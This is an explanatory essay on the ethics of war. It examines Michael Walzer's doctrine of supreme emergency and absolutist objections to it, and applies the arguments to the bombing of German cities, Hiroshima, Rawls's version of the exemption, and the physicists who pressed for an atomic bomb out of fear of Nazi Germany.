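# Supreme emergency and the absolute objection to building weapons of mass killing

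## What is the dispute about?

In the ethics of war, supreme emergency is the doctrine that a community facing an imminent and monstrous danger may deliberately kill innocent people when nothing else will avert it. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the doctrine its best-known form in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), borrowing the term "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill. Absolutists reject the doctrine because they believe no danger makes it right to kill innocent people deliberately. Some of them extend this objection to building a weapon meant for such killing.

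The early history of the atomic bomb is a hard case for both sides. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a short secret paper for the British government, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940). They expected one uranium bomb to release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and to destroy life over an area that would probably include the centre of a big city. Wind would carry radioactive material further and might kill people several miles away. They thought that Britain could probably not use the bomb "without killing large numbers of civilians", and that this might make it unsuitable as a British weapon. They still recommended starting production as fast as possible, because Germany might be working on the same idea, no shelter would protect a population against it, and the best reply they could think of was the threat of a similar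 bomb. Separating the uranium would take months even if all went well, so a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late.

Albert Einstein's letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, written seven months earlier, is more cautious. Three Hungarian refugees, Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, had persuaded Einstein, himself a refugee from Germany, to warn the president. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, Einstein and Szilard (1939) wrote that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port and some of the land around it. They asked for a permanent contact between the administration and the physicists, a secure supply of uranium ore, and money to speed up experiments. They did not ask anyone to build a bomb, and they did not mention the civilians who live around ports. The letter therefore gives much weaker support than the Birmingham paper to the claim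 that physicists knowingly urged a weapon of mass killing. In Birmingham, at least, the moral difficulty was apparent before anyone had isolated a gram of uranium-235, the isotope the bomb needed, as the American Nuclear Society notes in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

The main dates are these:

- **2 August 1939:** the date on Einstein's letter. The outbreak of war on 1 September delayed its delivery, and the economist Alexander Sachs handed it to Roosevelt on 11 October, according to the US National Archives' note on Einstein's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939).
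- **March 1940:** Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum. The catalogue entry for the Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* credits it with a role in setting up Britain's MAUD Committee, which studied whether a bomb was feasible, and later the British and American bomb projects.
- **June 1940:** France falls to Germany.
- **1942:** the United States starts the Manhattan Project, its programme to build the bomb.
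- **November 1944:** the Allies discover that German scientists have made little progress towards a bomb.
- **6 August 1945:** the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

### The rules of war

Just war theory treats whether a state may fight a war (*jus ad bellum*) and how it may fight it (*jus in bello*) as separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *War* lists the traditional requirements for each. To go to war, a state needs a just cause, legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, an expected good that outweighs the expected harm, and no less harmful way of achieving its aim. Once at war, its forces must aim only at military objectives, keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and use the least harmful means feasible.

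Whether a war is just is a separate question from whether it is fought justly. An army can fight a war of conquest by the rules, and a country defending itself against conquest can commit atrocities. This separation creates the problem of supreme emergency. Britain in 1940 had about as good a cause as a state can have, but on the ordinary view that cause gave it no extra permission to attack German families. Walzer's doctrine makes an exception when defeat would be terrible enough and close enough. The need to avoid defeat can then override a rule about how to fight.

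The supreme emergency exemption overrides noncombatant immunity, the rule against deliberately attacking people who take no part in the fighting. Lazar connects this rule with article 48 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in *The Morality and Law of War*. The protocol dates from 1977, so arguments about the 1940s have to rest on the moral rule rather than on this text.

In these arguments, "innocent" is a technical term for people who have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked, whatever they think or feel about the war. A clerk who cheered for Hitler is innocent in this sense, but an unwilling conscript is not. Some cases in between are disputed. Walzer would allow an attack on workers in a tank factory while they are at work, but not in their homes. He would not allow an attack on workers who process food, even if all of it goes to the army, because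 they make what soldiers, like everyone else, need to live rather than what soldiers need to fight.

Some later philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls revisionists, think this draws the line in the wrong place. Jeff McMahan, for instance, argues that people become liable to attack when they are responsible for a wrongful threat. Critics reply that this puts many civilians at risk, since as much as a quarter of the population of a modern industrial country may work in war-related industries, and many more pay taxes or vote. The objection is serious for theories of war in general, but it matters less in the case of the atomic bomb, because a city's small children are not responsible on any plausible account, and a bomb that destroys the city centre kills them along with everyone else.

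Noncombatant immunity does not forbid every act that kills civilians. If it did, nearly every modern war would violate it. As Walzer (2002) explains in *The Triumph of Just War Theory (and the Dangers of Success)*, if all killing of civilians is close to murder, then any war that kills civilians is unjust, so every war is unjust, and just war theory leads back to the pacifism that Augustine and his successors developed it to replace. Just war theorists therefore need a way to distinguish the deaths the rule forbids from those it may allow.

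Most of them use the principle of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation, which the entry quotes, has four conditions: the act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the harm.

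The standard example of the principle of double effect compares two bomber pilots whose raids kill the same number of civilians. The first aims at a military target and foresees that his bombs will also kill people living nearby. The second aims at the people, because their deaths will weaken the enemy's will to fight. If the civilians had all left the night before, the first pilot could still have achieved his aim, but the second would have had no reason to fly. The principle forbids the second raid because the pilot needs the deaths to achieve his aim. It may permit the first, provided that the target is important enough to justify the harm. Walzer adds that soldiers must try to reduce the civilian deaths they foresee and accept some danger to themselves in doing so.

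The principle has well-known weaknesses. Philosophers have not agreed on how to tell a side effect from a harm so close to the means that the agent must intend it too. The requirement of proportion is also vague, yet it can decide whether an attack is justified. For example, Frisch and Peierls mentioned that their bomb could be used as a depth charge near a naval base. A planner could say that he was aiming at the ships and that the civilian deaths from flooding and radiation were a side effect. His case would then depend almost entirely on whether the ships were worth so many lives. Someone who dropped the same bomb on a city to frighten a government into surrender could not make that argument, because he would be using the deaths to get the surrender.

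### Rules that can be outweighed

Anyone who accepts noncombatant immunity still has to decide how strong a rule it is. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, do not treat it as basic. They agree that killing innocent people is bad and conclude that there should be as little of it as possible. As Rawling explains in *Deontology*, a consequentialist may therefore hold that you are morally required to kill an innocent person if that is the only way to stop others from killing more.

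Deontologists deny this. They believe in constraints, which are rules against doing certain things even to bring about a better result. But they disagree about whether a constraint can ever give way. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast two views. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. On the other view, a constraint always counts heavily but may yield, especially when nothing else will prevent a catastrophe. Philosophers call this second view threshold deontology, because the prohibition holds until the harm of obeying it passes some very high level.

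Some invented numbers make the difference plainer. Say that an act would deliberately kill 1,000 innocent people, and that it is certain to save some larger number. A consequentialist who counts only lives will approve once the number saved reaches 1,001. A threshold deontologist will refuse at 1,001 and at 5,000, and will give way only at some much higher figure, which she may be unable to state exactly. For an absolutist there is no such figure. (Real cases are never this tidy. Nobody in 1940 knew how many people a bomb would save, or whether it would save anyone.)

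Defenders of supreme emergency hold that the constraint against killing civilians still matters when it is overridden, so they differ from people who say that the enemy's civilians deserved to be killed. There are two ways to argue that a deliberate killing was permissible. One is to claim that the victim had lost the right not to be killed, as a soldier is usually thought to have done, so the killing does not wrong her. The other is to claim that she kept the right but something overrode it, so the killing wrongs her even if it was the right thing to do overall. Supreme emergency is an argument of the second kind. A child in a German city had done nothing to lose any right, and Walzer does not deny this.

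There are four positions on the deliberate killing of innocent people in war. Consequentialists accept it whenever it does more good than any alternative. Defenders of supreme emergency forbid it in ordinary wars, including just wars that the right side is losing, and make an exception only when the danger is both imminent and monstrous in kind and other means have run out. Absolutists, such as the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, make no exception, though they may accept some wars and some unintended civilian deaths. Pacifists hold that war, or all killing in war, is wrong, either in principle or in every realistic case.

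These positions do not form a neat scale from permissive to strict. A consequentialist might approve of an air raid on a residential district that would shorten a virtually won war, if the benefits outweighed the harm. Walzer, an absolutist and a pacifist would all reject it. Walzer and the absolutists disagree about a small class of cases, but Frisch and Peierls thought their own case might belong to it. They faced a murderous enemy that might have been on the way to a weapon against which there was no defence.

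### Three separate questions

People who argue about the bomb scientists often run three questions together. It is possible to answer each of them without settling the others.

Whether there was an emergency is partly a matter of history: how close Germany was to a bomb, what Hitler would have done with one, and what a careful person could have known at the time. Decisions in war come before their results, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, as a first approximation, weighing expected harms, meaning each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If, to use invented figures again, there had been a one-in-ten chance that a Nazi bomb would kill a million people, the expected loss would have been 100,000 lives. A fairly small chance could therefore justify a good deal of alarm, and the discovery of November 1944 does not by itself prove that the alarm of 1940 was foolish.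 But the calculation does not show that the danger was imminent, as Walzer's exception requires, because a remote disaster can have the same expected harm as a close one.

The dispute is about whether an emergency can permit killing innocent people, which historical evidence can't settle. Someone can believe that it can and still deny that the prospect of a German bomb was such an emergency. An absolutist can agree that a Nazi victory was close and would have been an immeasurable catastrophe, but still say that Britain had no right to burn a city to prevent it.

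One question is whether building a weapon is the same kind of act as using it. Frisch and Peierls thought the two could be separated, since they wanted production to begin even if Britain did not mean to attack with the bomb. A bomb in storage kills nobody, and it may deter an enemy from using his own. But whoever builds it makes its use possible, and may have no say in whether or how it is used. For example, the scientists who first pressed for the American bomb out of fear of Hitler did not control where it was dropped.

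How much the question about building matters depends on the answers to the other questions. If there was a real emergency, and such an emergency can license killing the innocent, then using the bomb against Germany might have been permissible as a last resort, and it would be odd to condemn people for making it available for that purpose. If the danger fell short, or no danger is ever enough, then dropping the bomb on a German city would have been wrong, and the verdict on the physicists depends on how far the wrong of using a weapon extends to those who made it. An absolutist who wants to condemn Frisch and Peierls therefore needs a further argument, because the rule against killing the innocent does not by itself prohibit building a weapon. Fear of Hitler explains why Frisch and Peierls wrote the memorandum, but to justify it, their defenders must say what the two men were entitled to do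 about that fear.

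## When does an emergency become supreme?

Walzer answers this question in chapter 16 of *Just and Unjust Wars*, and he takes the chapter's title from a case in which he thinks there was no supreme emergency. In the first winter of the Second World War, Germany depended on a route through Norway for a very large part of its iron ore. Trains carried the ore from northern Sweden to the Norwegian port of Narvik, and German ships then took it down the coast, staying inside Norway's neutral waters. Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, wanted to mine those waters and force the ships out to sea, where the British navy could catch them. In a memorandum to the Cabinet, he argued that small countries must not tie Britain's hands when it was fighting for their freedom. He wrote that the letter of the law must not "in supreme emergency" obstruct the people who have to protect and enforce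 it.

Churchill used the phrase in the memorandum before he used it in the broadcast that some accounts give as its source. He made that broadcast as prime minister on 19 May 1940, according to the International Churchill Society, and Teaching American History prints the text as *Be Ye Men of Valour*. In it he promised drastic steps to get every ounce of effort out of the British themselves, whose property and working hours counted for nothing beside the struggle. In the memorandum he used the phrase as a reason for setting aside the rights of foreigners, and this is the use that interests Walzer.

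Walzer finds two arguments in the memorandum. The first, which he calls the sliding scale, is that the more just a side's cause, the more it may do to win. He rejects it because the Norwegians had done nothing to lose their rights, and the justice of Britain's cause could not take those rights away. The second is that in an emergency a government may override people's rights even if they have done nothing to lose them. Walzer accepts this argument but denies that it applied. The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, the British had full confidence in their navy, and the planners were hoping for a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and had a safe supply of ore for the rest of the war.

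### Close and serious

Walzer argues that an emergency is supreme only when the danger is both imminent and monstrous in kind.

Walzer insists on the second criterion because people at war tend to treat the closeness of a danger as sufficient justification. He cites the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer thinks this is wrong about individuals, who often have a duty to accept risks, and perhaps to die, rather than strike at innocent people. He also thinks it is wrong about states, because losing a war is not the same as being killed. Defeat may mean a small change to a border, an indemnity, a new constitution, the loss of independence or the murder of millions, and leaders will say in every case that their backs are to the wall.

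A plea of necessity rests on two claims, that the forbidden act is necessary for victory and that victory is morally necessary. When Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914, its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted the wrong and pleaded necessity. Walzer thinks neither claim held. Marching through Belgium was a convenient way to attack France rather than the only way to defend Germany, and Germany stood to lose only Alsace-Lorraine, some African colonies and the like. Churchill had a better case for mining Norwegian waters, because defeating Nazism really was morally necessary, but the mining was not necessary for victory.

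Walzer uses Nazism to set the standard for how serious a threat must be. He assumes, and expects his readers to agree, that a final Nazi victory would have been "immeasurably awful", and he supports this briefly by pointing to what the Nazis did in the countries they ruled. Lesser threats fall short of the standard to the extent that they differ from the Nazi threat.

Although Walzer does not spell this out, requiring imminence also stops leaders from using a remote chance of catastrophe to justify killing innocent people. If we treat an evil as infinitely bad, multiplying it by its probability gives no guidance, because even a one-in-a-million chance of it outweighs any number of dead civilians. There is always some small chance of catastrophe, so a leader who reasoned this way could kill innocent people at any time. Walzer's leader has to wait until the catastrophe is close. Even then he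 may not attack the innocent "so long as other means of fighting and winning are available", so the lack of alternatives is in effect a third condition, although Walzer names only two.

The Nazis threatened the whole of Europe, but Walzer is inclined to think that a threat to a single nation would be enough. This worries him somewhat, because we do not usually give individuals the same licence. Someone facing a murderer may fight the murderer but may not kill a bystander to save herself. Walzer considers whether nations are different because they may contain many more people than their defenders would have to kill, but he drops this idea because it would give large nations more rights than small ones. He suggests instead that people can live in a world with some murders, but that a world in which conquerors enslave or massacre entire peoples is unbearable. In his view, a political leader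 may sacrifice himself, but not his countrymen, to uphold the moral law. Walzer admits that he may not be able to explain this without giving communal life a kind of transcendence that he doesn't believe it has.

In *Emergency Ethics*, a lecture at the US Air Force Academy later included in his collection *Arguing about War*, Walzer (1988) said more about what a community stands to lose. According to the philosopher Gideon Calder's review of the collection, the loss that matters is that of a community's "ongoingness", as distinct from its territory, form of government, prestige or honour. Walzer can imagine only one greater loss, the destruction of humanity. He also states the limits more tightly in the lecture than in the book. The threat must be far more immoral than the response, the response must wait until the threat is close to succeeding, and it must be the only way to hold off that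 success. Calder objects that "our community" is an elastic phrase that almost any group under pressure could apply to itself.

### The bombing of German cities

Walzer believes Britain met these conditions for about two years, from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. During that time the Royal Air Force went from trying to spare German civilians to aiming at them. In June 1940 its orders required crews to identify their targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing. After the German raid on Coventry that November, crews were instructed simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 the aiming points were built-up areas, expressly not dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, recommended targeting working-class districts and thought bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. Over the whole war,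 by Walzer's figures, the policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000.

The shift had a technical cause. British bombers could operate effectively only at night, and their crews had poor means of finding their way. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the aircraft sent out attacked their target, and that only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. That is about 22 in every hundred of the aircraft sent out. A circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, which is bigger than many cities. A commander who sent such a force against a factory could foresee that the factory would probably survive and that many people living around it would be killed. Walzer thinks it would have been dishonest to call their deaths a side effect, so the principle of double effect could not justify the raids.

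The British could bomb cities, or postpone their bombing offensive and use the aircraft to support armies that were mostly retreating. The rules of war required them to postpone it, and some officers wanted to. Churchill had said in September 1940 that only the bombers could provide the means of victory. Walzer says that neither Churchill nor anyone else had a right to be so certain.

Walzer therefore imagines that he had to decide whether to bomb cities, and that Germany's eventual defeat would be far less likely without the bombing. He asks whether he should "wager this determinate crime" against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi triumph, and says he must. The deaths are certain but the benefit isn't, and even if Germany loses, he may never know whether the killing made any difference. He can defend himself only by showing that he studied the case as closely as he could, took the best advice,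 looked for alternatives, and was not acting out of hysteria or self-interest. He declines to put numbers on the probabilities, but says the bombing was more justified the more certain a German victory looked without it.

Walzer does not try to prove that supposition, though much depends on it. His figures on accuracy give some reason to doubt that the bombers of 1941 could do Germany decisive harm. He also reports that many experts think attacks on targets such as oil refineries might have ended the war sooner. At most, then, his argument supports leaders who reasonably believed that nothing else would work, without showing that the bombing of 1940–42 saved anyone.

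Walzer also denies that the killing was easier to justify because the victims were German. He imagines that stopping Hitler had required deliberately slaughtering people in French cities. The British would have found that wager much harder to make, because they were fighting on behalf of the French. But French and German civilians have the same right not to be murdered. If the wager seems acceptable only when the victims are German, it seems acceptable for some reason other than necessity.

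Walzer thinks Britain's licence to bomb cities ended in mid-1942 and that the bombing should have stopped then. His best evidence comes from Churchill, who recalled in July of that year that when Britain was fighting alone, it had planned to win by shattering Germany with bombing. Since then, the Russians had done enormous damage to the German army and the United States had entered the war, so there were other ways to win. Nazism was as evil as before, but its victory was no longer so close.

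Churchill wanted to go on, and the raids grew. The great majority of the Germans killed in the bombing died after the emergency had passed. Arthur Harris, who had taken over Bomber Command in early 1942, now argued that wrecking cities would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths overall. Walzer doubts this, and says it would not have justified the raids even if it were true. A supreme emergency concerns a community's survival, so winning sooner or with fewer deaths does not count as a justification when victory is coming anyway. His worst example is the attack on Dresden in 1945, when the war was virtually won. He puts the deaths there at about 100,000, which is too high. The Wilson Quarterly's *Sifting Dresden's Ashes* (2005) notes that the raid killed fewer people than the American attack on Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March 1945, which killed 100,000. The lower figure does not change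 Walzer's verdict, because the emergency was already over.

### Hiroshima and emergencies of one's own making

The case for the atomic bomb at first seems to be the same wager with better odds. By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost the war, but it would not accept the American demand for unconditional surrender and had over two million soldiers ready to resist an invasion. Truman's military advisers thought the fighting might last until late 1946 and cause as many as a million more American casualties. On Okinawa, between April and June, the Americans had suffered almost 80,000 casualties, and nearly the whole Japanese garrison of 120,000 had died. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, said that no one in his position could have failed to use a weapon that might save so many lives.

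Walzer takes this argument seriously, because the deaths of several million people would be a great evil, and if they were imminent, extreme measures might be justified. But he points out that it differs in form from the argument about Britain. In 1940 the British could say that if they did not bomb cities, the Nazis would win and slaughter their opponents. In 1945, given American policy, the argument was "if we don't do x, we will do y." James Byrnes, the secretary of state, defended the two atomic bombs by arguing that more people would have died if the air force had kept dropping incendiaries on Japanese cities. But the Americans were dropping the incendiaries themselves and could have stopped.

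A defender of Truman might answer that an invasion was different, since it would have been a battle between armies and the Japanese would have done much of the killing. Walzer replies that even a properly fought invasion was unnecessary. The United States faced a choice between invading and using the bomb because it demanded unconditional surrender. He says Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" than Hitler's, and it was enough to defeat them without overthrowing them. In his view, the United States owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation, and using the bomb without one was "a double crime". "More ordinary" is a mild description of a war in which millions of Chinese people died, but Walzer's conclusion does not depend on the comparison with Hitler, because by August 1945 Japan was nowhere near winning.

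This gives a general rule about self-made emergencies. A government cannot use a danger to excuse killing innocent people if it is itself threatening to cause that danger, or if it could end the danger by giving up an aim it has no moral need to achieve. The rule still allows Britain to plead emergency in 1940, because although Britain might have ended its danger by making terms with Hitler, it had a moral need to resist Nazism.

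The rule applies only to dangers that a government can still stop. Suppose that years of foolish diplomacy have brought a murderous enemy to a country's border. The government helped to cause the danger but can't now call the enemy off, so the argument about Hiroshima doesn't rule out the exemption. It also matters who claims the exemption. Because a pilot or a physicist could not change American war aims, as Truman could, the continuation of the war was closer to a fixed circumstance for them.

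In the *Dissent* symposium *50 Years After Hiroshima*, Walzer (1995) found the same pattern in another defence of the bombing, which claims that nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945 because their effects on Hiroshima and Nagasaki were so frightening. He thought this might well be true, and that Truman would then have had "moral luck", meaning that a good result nobody had aimed at affects how we judge him. But the next occasions for using the bomb were in Korea and Vietnam, and the United States was the country most ready to use it. So the defence amounts to saying that the Americans' wrongdoing in the 1940s kept them from doing wrong again in the 1950s and 1960s.

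### Dirty hands

Because the victims keep their rights, leaders who order the killing in a supreme emergency are, Walzer writes, "murderers, though in a good cause". They have dirty hands because they have done what their office required but are still guilty of a wrong. Walzer still considers such acts wrong in his 1988 lecture, where, in Calder's quotation, he says an emergency makes "great immoralities morally possible".

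This may sound like a contradiction, and Walzer half concedes that it is when he says that in these cases we must answer both yes and no, right and wrong. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, the philosopher Igor Primoratz quotes Walzer's definition of a moral dilemma as a choice between two courses that would both be wrong. Brian Orend, another writer on just war, calls supreme emergency a moral tragedy for much the same reason, as Bellamy (2004) reports in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*. Walzer's practical point is easier to accept. Leaders who feel no guilt will find the decision too easy, and they may make it again when there is no emergency.

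Walzer wants "some other way of assigning and enforcing blame" than having courts punish them, but he admits that he does not know what it would be. The closest thing he can find is the treatment of Arthur Harris, who, unlike other well-known commanders, did not receive a peerage after the war. When Walzer wrote, a plaque in Westminster Abbey listed the dead pilots of Fighter Command by name, but there was none for the bomber crews, who had suffered far heavier losses. Walzer reads this as the nation's way of dissociating itself from the bombing.

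The refusal to honour Harris is not a good example of dirty hands, and Walzer knows this. Most of Harris's campaign came after the emergency, when he faced no dilemma and should have stopped. The refusal was also unfair, since Churchill shared the responsibility and kept his honours. Walzer would have preferred Churchill to tell the country what wrongs had been done for its survival, and to praise the crews' courage while insisting that no one could take pride in what they had done. But Churchill never admitted that the bombing was a wrong, and Walzer thinks withholding honour from Harris was better than nothing.

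Walzer has no need to rewrite the laws of war, because he holds that those who break them in a supreme emergency are still guilty. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, reads him as thinking aloud about what ought to happen when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints no longer work, not as proposing a legal exception. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, sees less of a break with ordinary morality. He thinks we already understand well when large-scale violations of rights are justified, so a supreme emergency falls under the same rules and makes nobody's hands dirtier than war already does.

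### Rawls's version

The American political philosopher John Rawls adopted the exception and changed it. In his contribution to *50 Years After Hiroshima*, Rawls (1995) says that a decent democratic society must never attack civilians directly except in an "extreme crisis". He thinks Britain was in one when it stood alone against Germany. In his view, the crisis ended once Russia had clearly beaten off the first German assault, in the summer and autumn of 1941, though he allows that one might put the end in the summer of 1942, "and certainly by Stalingrad". Walzer's date falls within this range, but Rawls's first suggestion would end the exemption more than half a year sooner. Rawls says the United States never had the exemption in its war with Japan.

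Rawls argues that Germany could not be allowed to win because of the nature and history of constitutional democracy and its place in European culture, and because of the peculiar evil of Nazism. He explains that Nazism was peculiarly evil because Hitler accepted no possibility of a political relationship with his enemies and meant to rule them by terror and force. Rawls thinks a democratic people might do better to accept defeat if the enemy offers moderate terms and a decent relationship afterwards. A country judging its own case can therefore ask what its enemy would do with a victory, which is somewhat easier to answer than whether the enemy is as bad as the Nazis.

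The two men also disagree about who can claim the exception. Walzer's argument rests on the survival of a political community, and he doesn't say that the community has to be a democracy. Rawls writes about democratic peoples. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argues that human rights limit both why a state may go to war and how it may fight, and that they bind even "outlaw states", which are aggressive and violate them. According to Soderberg's *John Rawls on Just War*, Rawls uses the name "supreme emergency exemption" in this book and gives the exemption to democracies that face outlaw states. Medina, in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach*, objects that the exemption treats innocent people merely as means, which Rawls's own theory of justice forbids.

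Rawls denies that the supreme emergency exemption involves weighing interests. He says it requires judging whether certain objective circumstances are present, and if they are not, no number of lives saved will justify the bombing. Walzer agrees that bombing Hiroshima was unjustified, but he is more willing to say that calculation should decide what is permitted once the emergency is real. Rawls also says that Britain could "properly" have bombed Hamburg and Berlin during the crisis, and, unlike Walzer, he does not describe the leaders who did so as guilty in his essay.

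### The tests

Coleman reduces Walzer's doctrine to three conditions: the state is the victim of aggression, it is about to lose, and defeat would be catastrophic. That leaves out several things on which Walzer's own verdicts depend. A fuller set of tests, including Rawls's question about the enemy's terms, looks like this:

1. Is the community the victim of aggression? (Rawls would also require it to be a decent democracy.)
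2. Would defeat bring massacre, enslavement or the end of the community, rather than a loss of territory, prestige or power? If the enemy would offer tolerable terms, the claim fails.
3. Is the disaster close? It is not enough that it is possible, or that it would be terrible if it came.
4. Have other means run out, including negotiation and waiting? A reasonable chance of another way defeats the claim.
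5. Is there good reason to believe that the forbidden act would greatly reduce the danger?
6. Does the danger come from someone else? The claim fails if the people making it are themselves the threat, or could end the danger by giving up an aim they have no moral need to achieve.
7. Have the leaders studied the case, taken the best advice they could get, and checked that their fear is neither hysterical nor self-serving?
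8. Will they stop as soon as the danger recedes or another means appears? Britain failed this test after mid-1942.

A claim of supreme emergency must pass all eight tests. On Walzer's view, though not on Rawls's, leaders whose claim passes must still admit that they have done wrong and accept the blame.

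## Was the prospect of a Nazi atomic bomb a supreme emergency?

Walzer thinks the prospect of a Nazi atomic bomb was a supreme emergency, at least for the people who started the work. In one paragraph of *Supreme Emergency*, his chapter on Churchill and the bombing of cities, he answers the American critic Dwight Macdonald, who asked in August 1945 why the atomic scientists had all accepted "the assignment" and decided that it was because they saw themselves as technicians. Walzer replies that they went to Roosevelt on their own initiative, out of "deep moral anxiety", and that many of them were refugees with "an acute sense of what a Nazi victory would mean". In his view, the atomic scientists' "own supreme emergency" ended in November 1944 with the discovery that German scientists had made little progress.

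Walzer doesn't argue for the claim that the scientists faced a supreme emergency. He never applies the tests he sets for Churchill to their case, and a sincere fear would meet only part of one test. His phrase "their own" also leaves it unclear whether he means that there was an emergency or only that the scientists felt there was one.

The tests also need some adjusting, because Walzer devised them for leaders who are about to kill innocent people, and the physicists of 1940 were about to make calculations and order uranium. Whether building a weapon needs the same excuse as using it is a separate question. If it does, the danger has to be grave enough to excuse building it, and that depends on who was deciding and when. Refugee physicists pressed for research in 1939 and 1940. American officials turned research into production in 1942. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the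 Manhattan Project from that September, kept it going to the end. They knew different things, and it is fair to judge each by what a careful person in the same position could have known.

### What the builders feared

In February 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in Warsaw, worked out that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion. His first reflex was to behave "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease" (quoted in The Independent). He later worked on the bomb and then left, and he first explained why in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

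Rotblat worried especially about German scientists, because much of the work that led to fission came from Germany. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls thinking that war was only a matter of time and that Hitler could win it with the bomb. He spent the summer of 1939 torn between his belief that scientists should not make such weapons and his fear of what would happen if Nazism prevailed. The German invasion of Poland ended his indecision. By then he was in Liverpool without his wife Tola, whom doctors had judged too ill to travel. His biographer Brown (2025) writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that she did not survive the war.

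Rotblat wrote in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* (1996) that the scientists who began the British project thought they needed a bomb to stop the Nazis from dominating the world. Walzer measures other threats against Nazism, so no danger to a community ranks higher on his scale. The claim that a bomb would have brought the Nazis victory is weaker. German bombers killed tens of thousands of British civilians in 1940 and 1941 without forcing a surrender, and Frisch and Peierls expected one atomic bomb to destroy only the centre of a city. But a country with a monopoly on atomic bombs could keep attacking, with one aircraft per city, while its enemy had no comparable reply. A careful person could reasonably expect Britain to give in under such attacks. The United States was a much harder target, though some American physicists came to fear for their own cities too.

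So the danger passes the test of kind, and it plainly came from an aggressor. (In October 1939, when Roosevelt received Einstein's letter, the United States was neutral, so it could not yet claim to be a victim.)

### A danger years away

Imminence is much harder to show. In 1939 nobody knew whether a bomb would work. Rotblat and his colleagues in Liverpool then found that it was feasible but would take an enormous industrial effort. The first atomic explosion came in July 1945, nearly six years after Einstein's letter. In the ordinary sense of the word, the danger in 1939 or 1940 was not imminent.

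Defenders of the scientists can answer that closeness means something different when the remedy takes years. Suppose, with invented figures, that Germany will have a bomb in four years and that the Allies need three to build one. The Allies can safely wait one year. If they wait until the German bomb is a month away, they will face it for almost three years with no bomb of their own. On this view, the last moment at which a response can still work must be close, but the harm may be further off. This is a sensible reading of why imminence matters, because a leader who can safely wait still has other options, and here waiting would use them up.

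The long lead time is a good reason to start work, and it determines when a government has to decide, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real. Any government that wants a terrible weapon can say that it must begin now, because every slow project has to start long before its result is needed. A government that starts building a bomb in 1940 has also gained no permission to kill anybody in 1940. It has several years to find out what the enemy is doing before its last chance to drop the bomb.

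The Americans made poor use of those years. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists were as able as his own and had started at least as early. The conclusion also suited him, because he wanted the American work to go faster, though he did ask for more intelligence in the same memo.

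His assumption was half right. The Germans did understand that a bomb was possible, but they thought it would take more effort than they could spare. By the end of 1942 they had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, and they never turned their research into an industrial programme. Working from the same physics, competent people in the two countries disagreed about the engineering. American fear of a German bomb peaked in the same months that Germany was giving up on building one in time for the war.

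Another difficulty is that Walzer thinks Britain was justified in bombing cities only until the summer of 1942, when American production of the bomb was just starting. The emergency of 1940, when Britain stood alone, therefore can't justify producing the bomb. Defenders of production have to argue that a German bomb would have created a new emergency by letting Germany win a war it was otherwise going to lose.

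### Other ways to stop a German bomb

One alternative was to defeat Germany before it had a bomb. In August 1943, Groves, Bush and the other members of the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the project, considered the timing. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the Target?*, quotes their conclusion that if the war became "unduly" long, Germany might have a usable bomb before the United States, which might then have to "stand the first punishing blows". Conventional victory would remove the danger only if it came quickly, and ten months before the Normandy landing, nobody knew when it would come.

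Defence was less promising. Frisch and Peierls knew of no shelter that would protect a population. An air force could shoot down nine out of ten bombers and still fail to save a city if the tenth carried an atomic bomb.

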